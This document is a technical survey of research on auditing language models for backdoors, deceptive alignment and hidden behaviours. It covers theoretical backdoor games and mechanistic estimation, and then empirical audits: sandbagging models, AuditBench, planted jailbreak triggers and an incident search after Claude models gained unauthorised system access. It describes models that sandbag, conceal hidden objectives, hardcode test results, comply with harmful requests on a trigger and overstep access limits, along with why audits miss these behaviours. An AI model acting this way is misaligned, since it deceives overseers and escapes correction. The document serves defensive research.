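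The attacker gives the model an easy input, then feeds its answers back to it until it reaches an input that is too hard for it. The attacker encrypts that input. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so the defender cannot recognise this one as unusual, even with vastly more data than the attacker. But the defender can draw on the order of √K fresh samples, about 1,000 if K is a million, and improve the model just enough to answer. The attacker never sees the improved model, so they can't repeat the attack on it.

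The proof needs strong cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and the task is highly artificial. Because the trainer is honest, the result does not show that users can neutralise backdoors they cannot detect in generative models. But it does identify a difficulty in screening a language model by comparing its answers with those of a retrained copy, since most disagreements would be harmless differences in wording or approach.

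### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues at the research centre ARC studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model would behave well in training because it had inferred that it was being trained, then behave differently when it detected signs that training was over. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original function stands for a model that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored function for the deceptive model, and the trigger for an input on which it defects. The training process takes the place of the attacker, since nobody plants the behaviour.

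The condition on ε fits the analogy fairly well. Training would correct a model that often defected on training inputs, so defection must be rare there. ARC estimates that the VC dimension d of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters, and assumes that training data grows in proportion to d. Training would then remove any defection that occurs on much more than a 1/d fraction of inputs.

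The proven guarantee needs an even smaller ε. For a model with a billion parameters, 1 − 15dε exceeds one half only if ε is below about 3 in 100 billion. Each round of retraining would then use more than 6 billion samples. But VC bounds are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks, and a defender would benefit if learning works better in practice than they suggest.

The random trigger is a much more serious flaw in the analogy. A deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about whether it was still in training, so its triggers would not be a random draw from the training inputs. ARC concludes that the defence by retraining and voting probably relies on this flaw. Retraining may also produce another deceptive model, because a similar process produced the first. If the new copy starts from the same weights as the suspect model, it may acquire that model's traits through subliminal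 learning, from data that never show them.

Retraining can replace a strange function with a more normal one nearby. Christiano and colleagues proved that sampling at random from functions close to the suspect one works almost as well in the game. But either method helps only if the cooperative function is more normal than the uncooperative one. ARC worries that the reverse may be true, because pursuing a goal by whatever means work is a general strategy that many such methods might favour.

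Removing hidden behaviour without detecting it does not require the trigger to be random, because the guarantees hold for every input, including one chosen by the attacker. In this respect it is a better defence against deceptive alignment. But it requires the correct behaviour to be close to a simple mathematical function, and no one has described cooperative behaviour in that way.

The impossibility result for circuits may overstate the difficulty for ordinarily trained models, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated program with a punctured key. Trained networks are still obfuscated in the looser sense that they are hard to read, so ARC treats obfuscation as a possible obstacle in practice. A defender who had the original, unpunctured key could easily recognise the trigger, and developers may have a comparable advantage if they can observe the whole training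 process.

Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better. If a defender could recognise the mechanism a model uses to infer that training is over, it would not matter how the trigger arose. But they have few examples of such defences, and the one for decision trees also relies on the trigger being random. Otherwise, an attacker could choose an input that already leads to a deep leaf in the original tree.

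ARC therefore suggests variants of the game. In one, the attacker chooses the trigger, but the trigger must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would resemble the case of a model that defects only when it sees evidence that its developers could not easily fake during training.

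## Does watching training help the auditor?

A finished model doesn't show how training produced it. Someone who watched all of training would have seen each part of the model appear, along with the data and the drop in error that came with it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers devised the backdoor game, hopes that such an observer can learn things about a model that nobody could efficiently extract from its weights.

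### Finding and explaining

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a formal object from which an algorithm can work out how a model behaves. An explanation may be as long as the model and just as unreadable to people, but it must distinguish between different reasons for the same behaviour. For example, a model's prediction that a camera will show a smiling face could come from predicting that a happy person will stand in front of the camera or that someone will tamper with it.

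In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Paul Christiano argues that finding an explanation of a model may take no more computation than finding the model. The simplest case is training by random search. If the model and its explanation each take 40 bits to describe, and a quick test recognises a good explanation, then random guessing needs about a trillion attempts to find each, so explaining the model only doubles the computation. The same argument works whenever the explanation is no longer than the model.

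Local search tries small random changes to a model and keeps those that reduce the error. The explanation of the model must be updated after each change that is kept. If each step picks one of 1,000 possible changes to the model, one of about 1,000 possible changes to the explanation must be enough to update it. Christiano does not prove that one of them will be enough, and a small change to a program can greatly change its behaviour. Gradient descent is harder to analyse because it changes all the weights at once, and he says only that an argument for local search would very plausibly apply to it too.

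Explanations are not always shorter than models, however. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the result might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano therefore also counts the computation needed to run the model. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a strong correlation only if they often emerge from random starting positions, so a search through equally many random cells would find them too. He conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He knew of no clear counterexample and no strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

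### One test, two reasons for passing

Christiano takes his hardest test case from number theory, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). Fermat's test checks whether n is prime by computing aⁿ modulo n for some number a, called the base. If the result equals a, n passes. Primes pass for every base, and most composite numbers fail after a few tries. For example, 2¹⁵ is 8 modulo 15 rather than 2, so 15 is not prime.

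But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every base. If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) is 1 modulo p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So for each factor that does not divide a, a⁵⁶⁰ is 1 and a⁵⁶¹ equals a modulo that factor. If a factor divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a are both 0 modulo that factor. So a⁵⁶¹ equals a modulo all three factors, and therefore modulo 561. Composite numbers that pass for every base are called Carmichael numbers.

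The Miller–Rabin test also examines the steps on the way to a^(n−1). Since 560 is 16 × 35, we can start from 2³⁵ and square it four times:

| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, 1 has only two square roots, 1 and −1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, which is −1 modulo 561, 561 cannot be prime.

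Suppose gradient descent has produced a network that runs Fermat's test. An auditor can read every number it computes, but nothing in the test indicates that an unexpected square root of 1 matters. Without some way to get from Fermat's test to one that checks for such roots, the auditor can't tell primes from Carmichael numbers, even though they pass for different reasons. This becomes dangerous when someone searches for inputs that pass. A search for a multiple of 3 above 3 that passes for every base can only return a Carmichael number, such as 561. Similarly, a search for actions that lead to smiling faces on camera may return tampering if making people happy is harder.

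Mathematicians were in this position until the 1970s, when they found reliable fast tests. Christiano would like a way to describe the stronger test as a small modification of the weaker one, so that a search could find it with little extra computation. His best candidate is the AKS test, which replaces a in Fermat's test with a + X, where X is a variable. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ modulo n. For n = 3, (1 + X)³ is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the middle terms vanish modulo 3. For n = 4, a term 2X² remains, so 4 is composite. But Christiano had no automatic method for getting from Fermat's test to this one.

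Christiano knew of no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If no efficient test for tampering exists, even perfect labels would not help, because gradient descent would have no efficient rule to learn.

### Does every surprising property have an explanation?

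A search for explanations can also succeed only if they exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were threes, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates never map two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit on strings of 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

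- for every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

Researchers expect random reversible circuits to behave like random shufflings of all the strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. A circuit with property P therefore almost certainly has it for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and π can encode this fact.

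V may accept some circuits that lack property P, so it does not have to be a proof checker. For example, about 37% of the circuits that leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest have P by chance, and V must accept those. It will probably accept many of the others too, because they have the same visible structure. If V were never allowed to accept a circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, since it would give every unsolvable logical formula a short proof that it has no solution.

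*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The network has n inputs, n outputs, layers of width n, depth proportional to log n, random Gaussian weights and tanh units. It has property P if none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The conditions on V are the same as before.

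The networks use tanh because a random network resembles a random function only if its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. In very wide networks, each layer turns the correlation k between two inputs into a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on. The weight on 1 is zero exactly when the response function averages zero over Gaussian inputs, as tanh does. With weights of ½ on k and ½ on k³, for example, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.31, 0.17 and 0.09 over three layers. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on 1, k and k², a correlation of 0.5 stays at 0.5 however deep the network is. Standard ReLU units are worse because they push the correlation towards 1.

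But this version needs to be changed, because its property P is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks have none, and V cannot accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. With n/2 outputs instead of n, the average would rise to 2^(n/2) and the property would be rare. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

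Under both versions, the advice exists, but there may be no way to find it. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that an efficient observer may be unable to tell that a model has a backdoor until given advice that identifies it. For a planted backdoor, that advice might be the builder's key.

### Estimating behaviour nobody has seen

An explanation can help estimate how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model causes harm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce the harm once. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

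Hilton applies this to a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge convincing documents from 2032, but they can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name. A few documents in a huge collection might then trigger the harmful behaviour. The testers would only need to estimate the probability of harm over the whole collection, not find those documents.

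So far, searching for inputs has worked better than analysing the model's internals. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small language models, the best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. Two such methods beat the recombination of activations described earlier. Fitting a bell curve to the model's outputs was barely better than guessing a constant.

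Searching for triggering inputs doesn't help if they are infeasible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but an auditor who recognises the function can estimate that a random input would give that output with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Parulekar and Liu break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps, each with probability 1/10. Their method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target output, varies them at random and repeats. It doesn't assume that uncorrelated parts are independent, but it relies on a fitted model of typical activations.

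Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. The scoring rule in the earlier experiments penalizes an estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under rules like this one, recombination can score better because it tends to overestimate. When the two errors matter about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on models with one and four layers and roughly tied on a model with two. An auditor worried about a catastrophe may therefore prefer recombination, even though it is more biased.

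### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a general standard for such estimates. Let M be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x. The matching sampling principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
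- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)];
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of a tester who averages 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, G has to match the accuracy of 10,000 runs in about the time those runs take. The context stops π from just stating the answer, since π is a short string and cannot list the answers for every context.

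ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that G never extrapolates from inputs it has examined to those it has not. Suppose an analysis of a network's structure gives an average output of zero, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the 1s would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would still use an average of zero for the untested inputs. This difference matters for a model that might behave well only on the inputs its testers try.

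Structure could make up for the loss of sampling. Suppose a circuit on 100 bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50%, and only the first 10 bits affect the output. If π includes this fact, G can check all 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact answer. If G had time to check only 512, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires G to match sampling rather than beat it. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

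Under a second version of the principle, someone can find the explanation. For every training procedure T that turns random numbers s into weights, there is an explainer E that turns the same s into an explanation and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. If E takes as long as T, building and explaining a model takes twice as long as building it alone. The explanation is guaranteed to be accurate only on average over random s, so the guarantee does not cover a builder who rigs the random numbers, unless the rigging is also part of E's input.

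Proven results are mostly limited to random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network. It calculates each layer's averages, variances and higher-order correlations from those of the previous layer. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. The contest used narrower, deeper networks, and sampling won the first phase.

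Random networks have no learned structure to explain. For trained networks, ARC reported partial progress in 2025. It studied networks with a very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the final layer. In that case, its researchers believe they can build the explanation alongside training.

### Recording structure as it appears

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes how an auditor would monitor training, detect structure as training adds it to the weights, and convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would then calculate the probability of a catastrophe without one having to appear in a test, and training would continue until that probability was acceptably low.

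ARC's approach is meant to get around obfuscation, which can defeat every efficient method of analysing a finished program, even when the defender has the trigger. Suppose a model learns that a certain chemical would destroy the ozone layer. Whenever training adds such a fact to the model, the auditor records it too, so the estimator can recognise a plan that depends on it. ARC accepts that extracting all these facts from the finished weights may be infeasible, but thinks it is probably possible during training.

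Saving a copy of the model at every training step would not be enough, because each copy is as hard to read as the final model. One idea is to describe the process that produced the weights. For example, AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without human examples, can in principle be described by the rules of the games, a learning algorithm and some random numbers. That description is short, but turning it into weights takes as long as training did. The advice to the auditor might therefore be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to use. ARC calls many of these thoughts half-baked and does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

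Real data are another difficulty, because no analysis of a network can reveal how often people ask for help with homework. ARC proposes learning about the data from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, which nobody has done to the world. This reasoning fails if someone has poisoned the data.

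### The disagreement over the programme

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left because he had come to doubt that the programme could succeed. He puts the probability that it will achieve its full ambitions at roughly zero. He doubts the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, about square tables of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

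His main objection concerns facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing else inside the model explains this. But if an auditor may accept such regularities without explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what needs explaining. Requiring deeper explanations creates a different problem, because a model may learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning about gravity. A search for a connection between the two facts could use up its resources on physics that the model never learned.

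Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer plans to leave any purely computational fact unexplained. If a chess program is much less likely to win after losing its queen, a mechanistic estimate should predict the size of that effect more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Only facts about outside data may be left unexplained, and the search should prefer simple ones, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which involves very few of a model's parameters. A rule that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should look for simpler facts that account for the behaviour. The estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer, so the explanation doesn't need to choose among them.

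This reply answers the objection only if ARC can explain how trained networks compute, which is a bigger task than the one Matolcsi criticised. But it makes failure easier to recognise, because failure on a chess program in a fully specified setting can't be attributed to outside data.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at "less than 50-50". His evidence for this second claim is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have usually managed to explain them by hand. Whether the same holds when gradient descent finds both the phenomena and the explanations is an open question. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete,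 and says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

### When the learner helps convince the auditor

An outside auditor who did not watch training would have to trust the record of someone who did. ARC's principle does not require explanations to be checkable. If a training procedure tries many sets of weights and keeps a set whose average output is unusually high by luck, the explainer can report that this happened but has no short way to prove it.

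*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies what an auditor can verify without trusting the learner. The learner proposes a hypothesis and exchanges messages with the auditor, who then accepts or rejects it. The auditor should almost always accept if the learner is honest, and even if the learner is dishonest, should almost never accept a hypothesis whose error exceeds that of the best one in a given class by more than ε.

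Suppose each label is the parity of the bits at certain secret positions, except that 10% of the labels are wrong. An auditor who sees only random examples probably can't find those positions, but a learner that can query the label of any string can find them. The auditor then needs only a few hundred fresh examples to check the positions the learner found, because a wrong parity would match only about half the labels.

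Verifying that the learner has not concealed a better rule is harder. If the label is the majority of three bits, a learner could report just the first bit, which is right 75% of the time. The auditor could confirm the 75% without knowing that a perfect rule exists. To prevent this, the auditor uses the learner's answers to run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm described earlier. The auditor includes some of its own random examples, whose labels it already knows, among the strings it asks the learner to label. The learner does not know which ones these are, so it risks being caught if it answers falsely. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues proved that this works for functions made up of a few parities, with uniformly random inputs.

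Verification can also take less data than learning. For one class of VC dimension d, the auditor needs on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, while a learner needs about d. With d = 1,000,000, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million. For another class, verification takes nearly as many examples as learning.

These proofs guarantee a hypothesis's average accuracy, which is not enough to rule out a backdoor. With ε = 1%, a model that misbehaves on one input in a million can still pass. Making ε smaller than the triggers' frequency would require at least about as many examples as seeing a trigger by chance.

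## What have audits of language models found and missed?

Auditors of large language models have no such proofs. To test auditing methods, researchers hide something in a model, give the model to people or programs that don't know what is hidden, and count how often they find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one such auditing game in 2025. Their model had the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring of its answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included no harmless models, so it did not test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

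### Why an audit can fail

An auditor who finds nothing may have run the model too few times, had too little access to it, or used poor tools. It is also possible that no efficient method could have succeeded. These failures look alike from the outside, but an experimenter who knows what is hidden can separate them by changing one condition at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What happens if this is the cause |
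|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Run the same method more often | Success rises about as fast as the trigger's frequency predicts |
| Too little access | Add weights, training or data | The same people succeed in similar time |
| Weak tools | Try another method with the same access | Success rises at modest cost |
| Computational hardness | Do all of this and add far more computing | Nothing helps until someone supplies the secret |

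Computational hardness is the most difficult cause to establish, because the failure of every known method may only mean that nobody has found a good one. Gradient descent fails on large parities, for example, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. A convincing experiment would need a hidden structure of adjustable size, such as a key of n bits hidden in a model whose weights are all given to the auditors. If the fastest successful audit takes a million steps for 20 bits and eight million for 40, the number of steps grows like n³, and more computation will solve the problem. If it takes a trillion steps for 40 bits, the number doubles with every bit, as in an exhaustive search. Even then, the experiment covers only the methods that the auditors tried. A stronger case would also need a proof that a fast audit would solve a problem believed to be hard, such as LWE.

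Auditors can also use labelled triggers to check how hard a rule is to learn. If an auditor can work out the rule from a few of them, it was easy to learn, even if the first trigger was hard to find. If thousands don't help, the auditor should try a different learning algorithm before concluding that the rule itself is hard.

### Hidden capabilities

A model sandbags if it performs worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous capability from its developer. Further training could often restore the hidden skills of the password-locked models of 2024, described earlier. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor can also tell a locked model from one that lacks the skills. The test, at the UK AI Security Institute, used five models. A red team trained two to underperform unless the input contained a password. The other three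 were harmless, though some behaved oddly.

A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. It had the weights of all five models, their test results, and a weaker model that it knew to be clean. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, the team could prompt the models and read their activations but could not train them. In the second phase, which lasted 80 person-hours, it could also train them on up to 16 correct demonstrations. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

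| Model | What it did | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on computer security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The percentages it gave probably overstate its confidence, because it could win only by assigning at least 90% to every sandbagging model.

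Three of the four errors in the first phase were false alarms. Yew was a copy of the clean model the team already had, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. In a trial game with simpler models, a blue team had raised no false alarms and caught one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours. The games included only ten models and a single blue team, too few to give reliable error rates.

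Cedar escaped detection in the first phase partly because the team had too little access. Once the team could train the models, it took a single correct solution to a test question, trained the model on it many times, and kept the version that improved the most. Cedar then performed better than it did with its password. The team did not need to find the password, so the password did not protect the hidden capability, even if finding it was infeasible.

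Weak tools also contributed. During the first phase, the team used linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) trained to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also gave high readings for some harmless behaviour. The team had no reliable way to correct for this, so it did not trust the evidence against Cedar.

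Oak escaped detection in the second phase because the team ran out of time before training it on a correct solution to a security exercise. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues believe this result would have convinced the team, and that similar training would have cleared Yew.

However, a large improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training had done more than restore the hidden skill. Baobab improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, although it had no hidden skill. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one game, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning ones.

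Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of a task before measuring their ability at it, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The demonstrations need to come from the task being measured, because training on one task restored much of Cedar's performance on others but did not work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. General training against refusals restored none of the lost performance in either model.

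An auditor who doesn't know which capability a model is hiding may not know which demonstrations to write. All the tests in the game also had clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal.

### Hidden behaviours

Human auditing games are expensive, and a team cannot replay a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it, and was then trained, in either a weaker or a stronger form, not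 to admit the behaviour. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated every audit 16 times:

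| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one extra way of prompting the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and a method that alters activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The extra ways of prompting included text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. Agents that had to write the prompts themselves didn't use this tool in two thirds of their audits. When a second AI model wrote the prompts and returned the results, text completion became the most successful tool, at 58.0%. Both versions gave the same access, so the plain version failed because agents used it poorly.

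Access to the model's internals made little difference on average. The five tools that used it raised the success rate by 6.7 points on the models that were easiest to audit and by 0.9 points on another group, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with stronger training against admissions. A tool could still make a large difference on a particular model. Using chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. It discovered the bias in 14 audits with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and in 15 with text completion using a second AI model.

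Sometimes the agent had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that splits activations into recognisable features found some related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excitable during a conversation. The agent read summaries describing this but concluded that the model was trying to please the user. An agent better at interpreting evidence could have succeeded in both cases without searching further.

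The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers was much like one with a backdoor, because its behaviour depended on who the user claimed to be. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of these users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this method, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

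It is less clear why audits usually failed on the hardest group, the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against admissions. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The main comparison used the same agent and the same budget, so it does not show whether a more capable agent or a longer audit would have done better. Repeating the audits would probably help more with some behaviours than with others, since the agent reliably found flattery by chat alone but almost never found some other behaviours.

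Real audits may succeed less often than these rates suggest. An auditor who makes ten guesses still has to work out which one is right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure false alarms on clean models. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour changes only a small part of a model's internal representations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training.

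### Planted triggers

In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored versions of language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one group, a trigger such as a single added word made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The auditor had the weights but not the training data, and knew what the backdoor was meant to achieve.

It was easy to see that something was wrong with these models. They were easier to talk into harmful answers even without the trigger, and their accuracy on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of cleanly trained versions. Hughes and colleagues also tried the obvious internal measurement, the strength of the activation pattern associated with refusal, but it was no use as a detector because in most of the models it was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

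Finding the trigger was harder than noticing that the model behaved oddly. Hughes and colleagues tried a prepared list of candidate triggers and 12,000 random tokens, and recorded how often each made the model comply. In most models, the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens. The scan could therefore elicit the hidden behaviour without identifying the attacker's trigger.

Two methods that use gradients to build a suitable string found strings that worked, but recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. Hughes and colleagues then measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. They expected a planted trigger to interfere with these weights more abruptly than an ordinary string that happens to produce the same answer. Combining this measurement with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. All three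 methods had access to the weights, so the higher recovery rate came from better analysis.

The other 58% of failures don't necessarily mean that the problem is hard either. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 128,000 possible single-token triggers. Trying each of them on 100 requests takes 12.8 million short runs, a large but feasible number. The difficulty is deciding which of the successful tokens the attacker planted. Triggers of five tokens have about 3 × 10²⁵ possible combinations, which is too many to try, so an auditor needs a better method.

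Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend a model against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. Every language model already responds to countless phrases in special ways. An instruction to answer in Spanish, for instance, produces Spanish, and nothing in this mechanism marks it as harmless. An auditor therefore needs some idea of what counts as harmful to choose among such phrases. But the argument is too strong if it means that an auditor cannot find the trigger at all. Khilar's analysis of weights recovered parts of triggers without that knowledge, and the agent in *AuditBench* discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers without knowing what to look for.

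The auditor in this benchmark has no access to the training data because Hughes and colleagues assume that data containing a backdoor would be easy to spot, so an attacker would delete or withhold it. Such data may be harder to spot than they assume, since in subliminal learning a trait can pass through data that show no sign of it. The benchmark's backdoors are simple, and Hughes and colleagues expect a method that fails on them to fail on more sophisticated ones.

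### Has any failure been traced to computational hardness?

Nobody has traced any of these failures to computational hardness. In the sandbagging game, one demonstration exposed Cedar and would probably have exposed Oak too. In *AuditBench*, better prompts closed much of the gap on some models, but the cause remains unknown for the hardest group. For the planted triggers, a different analysis of the same weights raised recovery from 0% to 42%.

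Computational hardness is unlikely to explain why audits miss planted behaviours. Experimenters mostly plant them with ordinary fine-tuning, so the model has to be able to learn them from examples. Kaneko's result suggests that an auditor with the same examples could usually learn them too. Finding a first trigger without any examples can be much harder, but if one method fails to find it, that doesn't show that every efficient method would fail.

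None of these experiments planted any of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, so they provide no evidence about how well auditors would handle one. Outside an experiment, an audit that missed such a backdoor would not be recorded as a failure, because nobody would know the backdoor existed.

### What can auditors rule out in a deployed model?

When a company audits its own models, nobody can check the result against a known answer, so the company may learn of a miss only by chance. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The search identified three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search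 missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in these transcripts, which they discovered only while preparing material for outside evaluators.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The original miss was a failure of coverage, and examining more transcripts fixed it. The wider search could still have missed similar incidents that the first scan didn't flag, and it cannot show what a model would do in situations not in the transcripts.

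Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes broader claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as a backdoor does, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

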